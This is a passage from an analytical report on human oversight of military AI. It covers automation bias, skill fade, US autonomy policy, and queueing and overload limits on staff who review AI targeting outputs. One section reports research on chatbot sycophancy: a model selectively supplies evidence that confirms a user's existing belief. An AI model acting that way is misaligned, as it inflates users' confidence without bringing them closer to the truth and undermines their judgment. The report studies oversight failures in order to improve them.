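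*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports Shaw and Nave's finding that people did better with an AI when it was right and worse when it was wrong. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that participants accepted wrong AI answers 80 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, overriding both intuition and deliberate reasoning. People with high trust in AI were especially vulnerable to it.

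Participants accepted 80 percent of the wrong answers, so they caught only 20 percent, far below the cadets' rate. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the puzzles are designed to mislead, some participants would have given the same wrong answer without help, and they were civilians with little at stake. But the arithmetic in such puzzles is simple, so many who accepted a wrong answer could probably have found the right one by working it out. This suggests the problem was a lack of effort more than a lack of knowledge, and a course on how language models work may not correct it.

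Checking facts also does not protect users from sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with them too readily. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) distinguishes sycophancy from hallucination, in which a model introduces falsehoods. A sycophantic model's replies lean towards what the user already believes, and they may be true.

Suppose an officer thinks an odd formation of armoured vehicles is equally likely to be a feint or a screen for air defence, and asks a chatbot what supports the feint. The chatbot returns three accurate reports, each twice as likely if the formation is a feint as if it is a screen. If the reports were independent and impartially chosen, the odds of a feint would rise from even to eight to one, a probability of 89 percent. But if the chatbot would have found three such reports whichever explanation was true, the odds should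 stay even, and an officer who verified every report could still be far too confident that the formation was a feint.

Batista and Griffiths found a similar effect with a popular chatbot on its default settings. Its replies worked much like giving people evidence for what they already thought, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth", as quoted in Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*. Asking for evidence on both sides, as the soldiers in Pfaff's invented valley did, is a sensible precaution.

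Text is probably harder to check than a marked image. An analyst can look at the pixels under a yellow box and disagree with the label. To check a written summary, the analyst may have to open a dozen reports one by one, and nothing on the page shows what the summary left out. The prose can read just as smoothly when the facts are wrong. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who worked on an Air Force Research Laboratory paper about language models, told Defense One that AI-written text "washes away signals about who the author is". A staff officer may know that a certain captain always overstates enemy numbers, but that knowledge is of little use once a model has rewritten the captain's report in the same tone as everyone else's.

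Some images are also hard to judge, and a summary that links each claim to its source could be easier to check than a blurred image of a vehicle under a camouflage net. None of these studies had the same people check both text and images, so the claim that text is harder to check rests mainly on reasoning.

### Skills that fade and skills never learnt

Cognitive surrender is different from losing a skill. Shaw and Nave observed people who had an AI available. They did not test how well the same people would reason without one after a year of relying on it. Defense One refers to research suggesting that such reliance can erode a person's own ability. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on future capabilities, told the outlet that people who use AI more will use their brains "in a different way", and that they need to still be able to critique its output.

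The risk is easy to see in image analysis. Analysts who watched drone video for sixteen hours a day in 2017 saw a vast number of ordinary lorries. The work was miserable, but it taught them what an ordinary lorry looks like. If a model does the routine detection, analysts look mainly at what it has flagged and get less practice at searching for themselves. They also get less feedback on their own judgement. Participants in the aircraft experiments had to answer before seeing any advice, but an analyst using Maven may see the yellow box before forming an opinion. The cases left for people are often difficult and require the skill that routine practice used to build.

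An experienced analyst whose skill has faded might recover it through regular work without the AI. An officer who has never done the task by hand is in a worse position, rather like the participants who were guessing at aircraft and had little reason to prefer their own answer. Such an officer may notice that an output differs from earlier ones but cannot easily tell whether the earlier ones were right. A refresher course won't help much, because these officers would first need to learn the task by hand, ideally while there are still colleagues experienced enough to mark their work.

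Armies do not need to preserve every manual skill. If software plots supply routes faster and more accurately than people can, and its mistakes are quickly obvious, it may be fine to let the manual skill lapse. The case for keeping a skill is much stronger when it is the only independent check on the software.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on human judgement over autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It requires designers to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

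This does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. "Appropriate" also has no agreed definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was deliberately flexible, since the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. That flexibility is reasonable for a policy that covers everything from a ship's defences to a loitering drone, but it leaves examiners with nothing definite to test.

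The directive covers training more fully. The heads of the military services and certain other defence organisations must certify that operators "have been trained" to exercise appropriate judgement and to use the system carefully and lawfully. They must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. Displays must be clear to trained operators and show the system's status. Most autonomous weapons outside certain defensive and non-lethal uses also need senior approval before they enter service. The approving officials must verify that the training and the system together have been shown to allow appropriate judgement, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the requirement in an urgent case.

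These rules address knowledge of how a system fails, which is a strength, but they don't set a minimum share of errors that operators must catch. An operator could complete the course, catch only 30 percent of the system's errors and still count as trained. The rules also don't specifically cover teaching operators to contradict a commander.

The directive's scope is a larger problem for AI decision-support systems, because it covers only weapon systems. Maven can find and rank targets, but an aircraft or missile strikes them. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as identifying targets and cueing them to operators, so some targeting software might fall under the directive as part of a weapon. Just Security finds it unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action would fit. An analyst who uses a chatbot to summarise intelligence is probably outside the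 directive, so it would not require anyone to certify that analyst's training.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The memorandum also calls for expanded training, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

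Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), would set requirements for human judgement in the use of force by autonomous weapons. By July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Like the directive, Kelly's bill mainly covers weapons, so it may do little for the analyst using the chatbot.

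### Training and testing in practice

In March 2026 Defense One reported little evidence that the Pentagon was trying to keep users of AI tools sharp, or even monitoring how the tools affected them. A former senior military official who had worked on AI in combat settings said that, given the pace of deployment, "maybe that hasn't been put in place". This is weak evidence about the whole department, because it comes from one unnamed former official who wasn't sure. Some units may still train their users carefully. It also doesn't show that anyone broke the directive, which may not cover the tools in question.

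The same article reports that Anthropic, whose models military planners were using, feared that people without the training to evaluate the output would rely on it. One company official worried most that Anthropic had not validated its model for compiling target lists. The company also couldn't see how the armed forces used its tools, and learned only afterwards that they had helped plan the raid into Venezuela on 3 January. A developer without that information can't easily warn users where the model is likely to fail. The former official guessed that AI companies had perhaps one or two people on site to help users, if any. The former official also said that demand for new targets grows about two weeks into a conflict, once forces have worked through their prepared list. Staff would then have the least time for training and be under the most pressure not to object.

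By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a US-led political declaration that urges states to reduce the risk of automation bias by training the people who use or approve military AI. A draft text from UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025 also calls for measures to detect and correct that bias, but neither document requires anyone to pass a test.

No armed force appears to publish how often its staff catch AI errors, or to require them to show that they can do so before they use a system. Some may measure or test this in secret. US Army researchers have come fairly close to measuring it, collecting data from 114 soldiers in exercises, simulations and training to develop measures of calibrated trust in AI-enabled weapons. But these measure an attitude, and a soldier who trusts a system to a sensible degree may still miss a wrong label.

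A basic test modelled on the West Point experiment would be short, since the median cadet finished the whole survey in 12 minutes. A realistic version would take longer, because examiners would have to hide a few errors among hundreds of correct outputs, as they might in a reliance drill. They would also need to include objects the model had missed and, preferably, have a senior officer press the operator to work faster.

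## How many information flows can one person handle?

An analyst who catches every planted error in a test may still miss the same errors when reports arrive faster than one person can read them. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough idea of when that happens. In its simplest form, reports arrive at random and one human mediator reviews them in order, with review times that vary randomly around an average.

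If the mediator can complete m reviews an hour when working without a break, and a reports arrive each hour, the mean time from a report's arrival to the end of its review is

1/(m − a) hours

as long as a is smaller than m. Suppose a review takes 2 minutes on average, so that m is 30. At 20 arrivals an hour the mean is a tenth of an hour, or 6 minutes. At 27 arrivals it is 20 minutes, and at 29 it is 60. At 40 the formula no longer applies, because the backlog grows by 10 reports an hour for as long as the pace lasts.

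At 20 arrivals an hour, utilisation (the share of available time taken up by tasks that need action) is only 67 percent, but some reports still wait because random arrivals bunch together. The mediator may have nothing to review for ten minutes and then receive five reports at once, and can't review reports before they arrive. As utilisation rises, fewer quiet spells remain for catching up.

Some reports also take much longer than the average. At 27 arrivals an hour, about one report in twenty takes more than an hour. Backlogs also outlast the surges that cause them. If arrivals jump to 40 an hour for one hour and then fall back to 20, the mediator needs roughly another hour to clear the ten extra reports. If arrivals fall back only to 27, clearing them takes more than three hours.

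In *Modeling Supervisory Control in the Air Defense Warfare Domain with Queueing Theory* (2005), the US Navy researchers DiVita, Morris and Osga compared a version of this model with a real operator. In a simulated scenario set in the Sea of Japan, the person coordinating air defence received a task about every 42 seconds. Each took about 17 seconds to do, plus an estimated 3.6 seconds to select. The coordinator was therefore busy with these tasks a little under half the time, yet the average task took 40.9 seconds from arrival to completion, and half of that was waiting. The model gave an average completion time of 40.8 seconds.

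DiVita and colleagues got that close only by assuming that the coordinator would finish looking at the tactical map before starting a new task, and by fitting the model's spread of task times to the coordinator's. An earlier version with a wider spread gave 44.9 seconds. The data covered one operator and 46 tasks, and the model was adjusted to those same data, so the match shows that a queue can describe this kind of work but not that it could have predicted it.

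### Switching, interruptions and forgotten tasks

The example so far leaves out the time spent switching between tasks. A switcher who turns from a target in a valley to a question from the air component has to find the right material and recall what the question was about. Suppose this adds 20 seconds to each review, so that m falls from 30 to about 25.7. At 24 arrivals an hour, the mean time to completion rises from 10 minutes to 35. Armoured vehicles moving at 20 kilometres an hour would travel about 3 kilometres in 10 minutes and nearly 12 in 35, so the longer delay could make the report useless.

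| Arrivals per hour | Time per review | Utilisation | Mean time to completion | Average number of reports waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 min | 67% | 6 min | 2 |
| 24 | 2 min | 80% | 10 min | 4 |
| 24 | 2 min 20 s | 93% | 35 min | 14 |
| 27 | 2 min | 90% | 20 min | 9 |
| 29 | 2 min | 97% | 60 min | 29 |
| 40 | 2 min | Over capacity | No stable mean | Grows by 10 an hour |

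The Navy figures show the same effect on a smaller scale. The simple formula gives 28 seconds from a task's arrival to its completion, but 39 seconds when it includes the 3.6 seconds for selecting the task.

The 20 seconds in the example is an assumption, and a real figure is hard to measure. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, define a switching cost as the time an operator needs to regain the right mental picture of a problem. They tried to measure it by tracking people's cursors, which showed when someone had started work on a particular drone but not when that person had understood what was wrong with it.

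The time it takes to switch attention between information flows probably isn't constant. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, ran a simulation with 74 participants and several types of unmanned vehicle. The busier participants were, the longer vehicles waited because of delays in switching attention. If staff officers behave the same way, they take longest to switch when they are busiest.

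An interruption takes more time than an ordinary switch because the mediator has to return to the review afterwards. If every review in the example were interrupted once, and returning took another 20 seconds, m would fall to 22.5. At 24 arrivals an hour, the mediator could no longer keep up, even before counting the time spent on whatever caused the interruption. Chat channels often cause interruptions in operations centres. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) cites several reports that military staff often do their main task worse when they try to follow more than one channel.

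People also overlook or forget tasks, which the bank clerk in the model never does. In the experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, 12 people, most of them officer cadets or serving military personnel, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. During two half-hour sessions they changed the drones' routes as threats appeared and answered questions from a simulated superior. Operators took an average of 81.5 seconds to deal with a drone's problem. A drone waited an average of 35.0 seconds when it was queued behind another drone, and 263.7 seconds when the operator had not noticed or had forgotten that it needed help.

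Some operators forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, and others let a drone fly into a danger zone. The researchers counted this kind of waiting only when the operator was not busy with another task, so lack of time did not cause it. This waiting was still significantly longer in the busier session, which suggests that workload made people lose track. The waits varied widely, and 12 people are too few for precise averages, but a mediator with no visible backlog may still have work waiting.

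### Fan-out

Robotics researchers have studied a similar problem, which is how many vehicles one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, meaning how long it can run by itself before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to put it right. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, used that name for the number of robots one person can operate at once. The usual formula is

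fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly for 8 minutes without help and then needs 2 minutes of attention, fan-out is 8/2 + 1, or 5. The operator spends 2 minutes on each of five drones and gets back to the first just as its 8 minutes run out.

That only works if the drones need help in perfect rotation, with the operator busy 100 percent of the time. If the neglect and interaction times vary at random around the same averages, as in the queue model, each of the five drones waits about 2.5 minutes whenever it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the formula:

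fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With a wait of 2.5 minutes, the formula gives 8/4.5 + 1, or about 2.8 drones. That is slightly too low, because drones in a smaller group also wait less. Adjusting the wait to match the group's size gives between three and four drones.

When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits from their experiment, their estimates of how many drones one person could supervise fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software. The drop was smallest when the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Forgotten problems therefore reduced capacity even with a human on the loop. The drop was largest with a planning aid that highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones.

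Estimates from other experiments depend heavily on what the software does. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared nine studies in which one person handled between 1 and 12 vehicles. With little automation beyond basic flight control, the limit was one drone. The limit was four or five when software helped with navigation and the person approved its plans. Estimates of 8 to 12 came only from systems that steered themselves or acted unless the operator objected. The estimate of 12 was for cruise missiles, which the operator could send to a new target but did not have to fly.

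These were all simulations, and in most of them an expert observer decided whether the operator's performance was acceptable. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues also describe a later model that penalized fuel use, missed targets and delays. In that model, performance was best with two to four drones and much worse beyond about five. So an operator may be able to keep eight drones in the air but use them less well than someone with four.

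Almost all of these experiments used identical vehicles doing similar tasks. A switcher may handle fewer items than a drone operator, but more kinds of them. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues suspect that the variety of items may limit people more than the number does. This is plausible, but they had almost no experimental evidence on it.

### Is there a limit at 70 percent?

Cummings and Mitchell, citing earlier experiments, write that performance suffers significantly once utilisation passes 70 percent. *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task*, by Lee, Kolling and Lewis, traces the idea to Schmidt's 1978 study of air traffic control, in which delays rose quickly as utilisation went from 65 to 75 percent. A 2007 experiment with cruise missiles and a 2010 experiment with drones found a similar limit. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor who co-wrote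 most of the drone studies described here, worked on both, so the three results are less independent than they look.

In the queue formula, delay rises smoothly with utilisation, with no threshold at 70 percent. If each review takes 2 minutes, the mean time to completion is 5.7 minutes at 65 percent utilisation, 6.7 at 70 percent, 8 at 75 percent and 20 at 90 percent. A limit of around 70 percent is reasonable, but 65 or 80 would be just as defensible, because the right limit depends on how much delay is acceptable.

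Lee and colleagues measured mistakes instead of delays in an experiment where 28 students set the speeds of simulated aircraft so that none came too close together. The students worked continuously between short breaks, and their utilisation, measured from the start of the latest break, ranged from 33 to 90 percent. The share of decisions that failed to prevent a conflict rose roughly in a straight line, with no obvious sudden jump, from about 28 percent at the lowest utilisation to 36 percent at the highest. However, utilisation always rose with time since the last break, so tiredness could explain some of the increase. The students also had only five minutes of training, and trained controllers would presumably make far fewer mistakes.

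Keeping operators busy no more than about 70 percent of the time is still a sensible planning rule, because it leaves some time for surges, interruptions and unexpected tasks. In the fan-out example, four drones would keep the operator busy 69 percent of the time, and five would raise that to 80 percent.

Too little work can also cause problems. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), 24 people monitored three to nine driverless cars in a simulation of suburban Coventry and passed any car in difficulty to a separate remote driver. They monitored best with five to seven cars and coped with brief surges to nine. With only three, they tended to micro-manage, and handed over cars that didn't need help. The result applies to pure monitoring on suburban roads, so it can't be used to decide how many information flows a mediator in a targeting cell can handle, because the mediator must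 also judge each case.

### Pilots, swarms and software agents

In Ukraine, one person supervising many drones is still the exception. Reuters' *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) reported that pilots still flew most drones there in June 2026. The usual ratio is one operator per drone, according to *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a commentary published by the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. The commentary adds that elsewhere several people commonly run a single uncrewed system. Some older drones need as many as 150 to 200 people, including maintenance and targeting crews.

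The fan-out formula accounts for the Ukrainian ratio quite well. A pilot who steers a small attack drone through its camera can't look away, so the drone's neglect time is close to zero and fan-out is one. Buying more of these drones doesn't help without more pilots, and RUSI says each pilot takes three to four weeks to train. Pilots are also in great danger, and one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. These are strong reasons for one-to-many control, in which software flies the drones while a supervisor sets their tasks and authorises strikes. The RUSI commentary argues for it but gives no measurements of how many drones a supervisor could handle in combat.

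In the near term, Ukraine aims to let operators control drones from anywhere in the country. This would take operators out of immediate danger, but a slow link can lengthen every interaction and so reduce fan-out. Cummings, an academic and former Navy fighter pilot, warns in Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) that communication delays or a stressed remote operator could lead to deaths.

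The most optimistic evidence comes from a study of one person supervising a swarm of 100 ground and air robots. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* reports that, during one part of a mission, an algorithm rated the supervisor's workload as normal in 95 percent of its estimates. The longest overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds. This suggests that the number of machines matters much less than the number of decisions a person must make for them. But a normal workload doesn't show that the supervisor noticed everything that went wrong, and a supervisor overloaded for three and a half minutes could fail to stop a robot from striking the wrong building.

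For mediators who review targets, the number of decisions is a better measure of workload than the number of drones. Ukraine's Avengers software can flag up to 12,000 enemy assets a week for people to validate, according to The Cipher Brief. That is about 71 an hour around the clock, more than twice what the mediator in the example could review. At 2 minutes each, the weekly total is 400 hours of work, so four people on duty at all times would have a utilisation of about 60 percent. An army of about a million can find those people, so the average volume need not overwhelm anyone. Overload is more likely when an attack produces a large share of the week's detections in one sector within a few hours, or when a case takes 20 minutes instead of 2.

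AI agents that write plans could be harder to supervise than drones. As an invented example, if one of the agent clusters in the CSIS proposal delivers a new plan every 30 seconds and a careful reading takes 5 minutes, the fan-out formula gives 0.5/5 + 1, or 1.1 clusters per officer. The agents could wait for the reader, but that would give up much of the speed they were meant to provide. In comments to Reuters, Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, asked, "how do we keep up with making decisions that autonomous systems propose?" The drone experiments offer only an analogy, so any claim about how many agent teams an officer can supervise is still largely a guess.

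### Where the queue model fails

People work faster as a backlog grows, but the queue model assumes that the mediator's pace stays the same. A mediator who receives 40 reports an hour must average less than 90 seconds per review to keep up. At 72 seconds per review, the mean time to completion is 6 minutes, the same as for 20 reports an hour and 2-minute reviews. The hurried mediator may judge less well, but a chart of delays would not show the difference.

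A mediator who receives 40 reports an hour can also skip every second one, which brings the load back to 20 an hour and the average delay for the reviewed reports to 6 minutes. If a colleague takes half the reports instead, the delay is the same but every report gets read. Most staffs also put urgent reports first, which shortens the wait for those and lengthens it for the rest. Putting urgent reports first hardly changed the overall average in the Navy scenario, but only 7 of the 46 tasks had high priority.

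Reports in a battle can arrive in bursts, because several sensors may pick up the same column of vehicles within a minute and each detection may lead to requests for more information. DiVita and colleagues used only the first 33 minutes of a 90-minute scenario because the arrival rate was steady during that period. They acknowledge that a changing rate needs a more complicated model.

Operators create some of their own work. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, studied people supervising a network of vehicles whose software regularly prompted them to consider new plans. Those who ignored the prompts and often ordered their own changes increased their workload and made the network perform worse. People with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the software and did better. In the queue model, they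 would appear only as people who received fewer tasks.

The formula is therefore more reliable for warning of overload than for predicting delay. A mediator who receives 40 reports an hour and needs 2 minutes to review each one properly has 80 minutes of work every hour. If no backlog appears, the mediator must be hurrying, skipping reports or passing them to someone else.

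## How does overload change people's decisions?

A human mediator who gets 80 minutes of work every hour has to handle the extra 20 minutes somehow. In 1960 the psychiatrist James G. Miller argued that cells, people and organisations react to too much information in similar ways. He listed seven responses, shown here with invented examples from a command post.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Omission | An analyst never opens one detection because three more arrive during a phone call. |
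| Error | An operations officer copies one column's grid reference into the strike request for another. |
| Queuing | An intelligence officer leaves thirty drone reports for the night shift. |
| Filtering | The staff agree to look only at armour and air defence, and to ignore lorries. |
| Approximation | An analyst reports "about ten vehicles" without identifying any of them. |
| Using other channels | The duty officer passes half the video feeds to the air component's analysts. |
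| Escape | A watch officer mutes the chat window and stops reading it. |

Queuing is the only one of these responses to overload that is certain to cause a visible delay. Filtering and omission both leave reports unread, but a commander can inspect and change the rule used for filtering, whereas nobody may know what an analyst has omitted. People can also push work back to the sender, as the psychologist Stanley Milgram noted of city dwellers in 1970. A headquarters does this when it tells drone units to identify every vehicle before reporting it.

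Miller also predicted that as the load grows, people at first process whatever arrives, then their output levels off, and under a still heavier load it falls. He thought responses like those in the table make the fall gradual instead of sudden. Taylor (1971), in *A Revised Approach to the Problem of Information Overload*, mentions a case that fits this prediction, in which information processing at the American Stock Exchange broke down in 1959 after orders suddenly quadrupled. He also describes an experiment in which people watched up to 12 sources of information through separate windows. They did worse as the number of windows grew and as messages overlapped. Reports to a switcher also overlap when several sensors pick up the same attack.

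Taylor doubts that people, like telephone lines, have a fixed capacity for information. Some experiments sped up the signals without showing that people had more information to process, so they may partly have measured how fast people could move their hands. In another experiment, people at first responded more slowly when there were four possible lights than when there were two, but the difference disappeared with enough practice. People do have a limit, but it depends on the task and how well they know it.

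### Does more information make decisions worse?

Miller's curve concerns how much people process. According to a related claim, usually called the inverted U, more information improves decisions up to some point and then makes them worse. *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations* (Eppler and Mengis, 2003) reviews 97 articles from marketing, accounting, organisation science and information systems, and describes the inverted U as controversial but "finally confirmed".

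The inverted-U curve relating information load to decision-making goes back to work by Schroder, Driver and Streufert in the 1960s. In one of the original experiments, groups played a tactical game about the invasion of an island and received differing amounts of information. The researchers counted how many decisions built on one another, which rose and then fell as information increased. This count doesn't measure whether the decisions were good, since a staff can link many decisions together in pursuit of a bad plan.

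*Coping with Information Load*, a 1986 review by Rudd and Rudd, describes later results as mixed. Early studies of shoppers found that too much information led to worse choices, but reanalysis of the data and further research generally found that more information led to better ones. Only one study of clinical psychologists making diagnoses reported overload. In most of the others, extra information improved accuracy or made no difference.

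The shoppers and psychologists had no explicit time limit, which probably explains much of the disagreement. When Hahn and colleagues varied time pressure, more information improved decisions if people had as long as they liked. Under time pressure, more information improved decisions up to a point and then made them worse, as the inverted U predicts. The curve therefore seems to describe decisions fairly well only when people are short of time. An intelligence officer with a free afternoon may well benefit from forty reports that would be too many to read in ten minutes.

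Rudd and Rudd also object that many laboratory studies gave participants a fixed set of information and did not let them screen it. Outside the laboratory, people skim, stop when they have enough, or ask a colleague. These studies may therefore exaggerate how soon people become overloaded, although a mediator who must approve every item in a list is in much the same position as the participants.

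The accounting researcher Errol Iselin suggests why more information might make decisions worse. Relevant information reduces uncertainty, but each new item usually reduces it by less. Irrelevant information does harm from the first item, because people have to use attention to reject it. Suppose an officer wants to know whether a halted column marks an artillery staging point. The first drone video helps a lot, and an intercepted radio message may help too. A fifth video of the same lorries adds almost nothing but still takes two minutes to watch, and a report about another valley adds nothing. Extra information starts to do harm when the next item is worth less than the attention it takes, so the limit isn't a fixed number of feeds.

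### Skill, presentation and confidence

Experience can reduce the attention each item takes. A novice looking at eight vehicles has eight things to remember, but an experienced analyst may recognise the spacing and see one air-defence battery. Psychologists call this chunking. Eppler and Mengis cite studies in which skill, experience and motivation affect how much a person can process. They add that people can use concise, consistent information faster than badly organised information, so eight vehicles are easier to take in on a map than in eight separate messages.

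However, greater ability doesn't always move the turning point. In the island game, the researchers grouped people by whether they had scored high or low on a test of abstract thinking. The high-scoring groups linked more decisions together, but both kinds of group peaked at the same amount of information. The test measured a general style of thinking, not knowledge of the task, so the result doesn't show whether an expert on Russian air defence could handle more reports about it.

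Hartmann and Weißenberger reviewed 57 articles on information overload in accounting, in which participants typically used financial figures to judge whether a company was heading for bankruptcy. Experience made decisions more accurate, and having more time tended to help. When given more information, people were less consistent, agreed with one another less and used a smaller share of it. Their calibration (how well their confidence matched their accuracy) also got worse. Yet most of the articles found no significant link between the amount of information and people's confidence.

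If the same is true of intelligence staff, an overloaded analyst may be wrong more often but sound just as sure. Asking analysts how confident they are would then be a poor way for commanders to detect overload. Comparing two analysts' answers to the same case might work better, because disagreement seems to increase under overload.

In the US Air Force, Tucholski (2021) argues in *Future Command and Control* that human decisions get worse as access to information increases, unless people have relevant training and knowledge. This is too strong as a general rule, because extra information often did no harm when people had time. Her point about training fits the accounting studies better. She also expects that people facing masses of data won't necessarily take longer to decide but will probably miss something crucial, which is a good reason not to judge a headquarters by speed alone.

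### Missed failures when people have several tasks

People also check machines less when they are busy. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while software watched for system malfunctions. The software sometimes missed a malfunction, and participants were supposed to catch it. The software's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others.

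After about 20 minutes of monitoring software alongside other tasks, people were much worse at detecting its failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. The researchers called this complacency, meaning that people check a machine less than they should because it seems dependable. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the software's reliability varied.

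The flight simulation is some of the most relevant evidence on targets that a model fails to mark, which the aircraft experiments could not test. It suggests that people can notice such failures but often don't when they have other work. In the terms used for switchers, they had the competence but not the capacity. An army that tests its analysts on one task at a time would overestimate how many failures they catch in a busy headquarters.

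It also suggests that a model's steady performance can make analysts complacent. An analyst may stop checking a model that has missed the same small share of targets every day for a month, whereas noticeable failures on some days would give them a reason to keep checking. An erratic model isn't necessarily preferable, since it may also make more mistakes. And a desktop simulation can't establish how long complacency takes to develop in combat, where analysts may see the consequences of what they miss.

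In a 2010 review of the wider research, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention, that experts show it as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. This is compatible with the finding that experienced people make more accurate decisions with accounting data. Experience helps people interpret the information they are looking at, but it doesn't ensure that they look. A veteran analyst who could recognize a decoy in seconds might still miss it if the model marked nothing and the analyst was answering a question from the air component.

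### Approving everything and ignoring everything

As well as making people complacent and too trusting of a machine, overload can make them ignore it. This is called alarm fatigue or alert fatigue, and its usual cause is a long run of false alarms. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, discuss it in cyber defence, where AI systems flag suspicious network activity and write out step-by-step reasons for a person to review.

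In a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, a security company, teams that monitor networks received an average of 4,484 alerts a day. They could not deal with 67 percent of them, and said that 83 percent of all alerts were false. If the teams had picked which alerts to examine at random, they would have left about 3,000 a day unexamined, including some 500 that were not false. Trained analysts presumably choose better. But Vectra AI sells products for detecting attacks, so it has an interest in showing that teams can't cope. Hospitals have a similar problem. Studies have found that between 85 and 99.4 percent of clinical alarms are invalid. Staff who hear many false alarms respond more slowly to real ones.

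Conklin and colleagues apply this to a submarine, where a fire control technician helps track other vessels and plan the use of weapons. In their scenario, the technician also watches a cybersecurity display covering nearly a thousand devices. Evidence of an intrusion appears in the same list as a warning about old printer software. The crew can't fix some of the faults at sea, and other alerts will never clear because the way the system was installed causes them. The technician learns to close whole types of alert without reading them, and eventually tunes out the display. The technician is busiest in shallow, crowded water, which is also where an intrusion could do the most damage.

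The paper presents an argument and a system design, but no new data. Its main idea is that a submarine's existing measurements, such as its depth and the number of vessels nearby, could be used to estimate how busy its crew are. Conklin and colleagues claim that these measurements predict how well people review alerts, but they call this "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result". Their account of alarm fatigue has better support because it draws on earlier studies of hospitals and security teams.

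People can come to approve everything or ignore everything by the same reasoning, in which they judge the machine's record instead of the case in front of them. If a targeting model is right 90 percent of the time, an officer who approves every nomination without looking will also be right 90 percent of the time. A technician who ignores every alert will be right 83 percent of the time if 83 percent of alerts are false. Both save a great deal of attention, and on most days nothing seems to go wrong, but the officer catches no bad targets and the technician catches no intrusions.

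Whether overloaded people approve too much or ignore too much may also depend on what happens if they do nothing. An unanswered target nomination stays in a list, where a superior may ask why it is still there. A cyber alert can scroll off the screen without anyone asking about it. The same tired officer could approve every target and ignore every alert in one shift, so a commander can't tell from how an officer uses one system whether that officer trusts machines too much or too little.

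Fixing one mistake can encourage the other. If engineers make a detector more sensitive to miss fewer launchers, it will usually produce more false alarms, and analysts may start to ignore it. If software hides doubtful alerts from a busy operator, the remaining alerts will be right more often, and the operator may stop checking them. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that their design carries this second risk.

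### A three-step decline

Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, combine several of these effects into one account in their essay *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*. The title refers to an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When they fall behind, they hide the unwrapped chocolates in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees that none have got through unwrapped and orders the belt to go faster.

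Hill and Gerras expect human checks on AI to deteriorate in a similar way during high-intensity war. They predict that demand for fast, complex decisions will rise, a backlog will form, and the people responsible for the decisions will improvise to clear it. The essay uses this prediction to argue against relying on human approvals, but approvals could deteriorate and still be worth having. Because the essay is an argument and not an experiment, each step needs separate evidence.

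Hill and Gerras forecast that demand will rise as sensors, autonomous systems and networked operations spread. The volume of detections from Ukraine's Avengers software fits this forecast well. They also say that people will have less control over how much time they have. The experiments suggest that this matters more than the volume of information, because people without a deadline mostly coped with extra information. Some military deadlines are outside anyone's control, such as the arrival of a missile, but commanders set others, such as when they want two hundred buildings checked by the evening.

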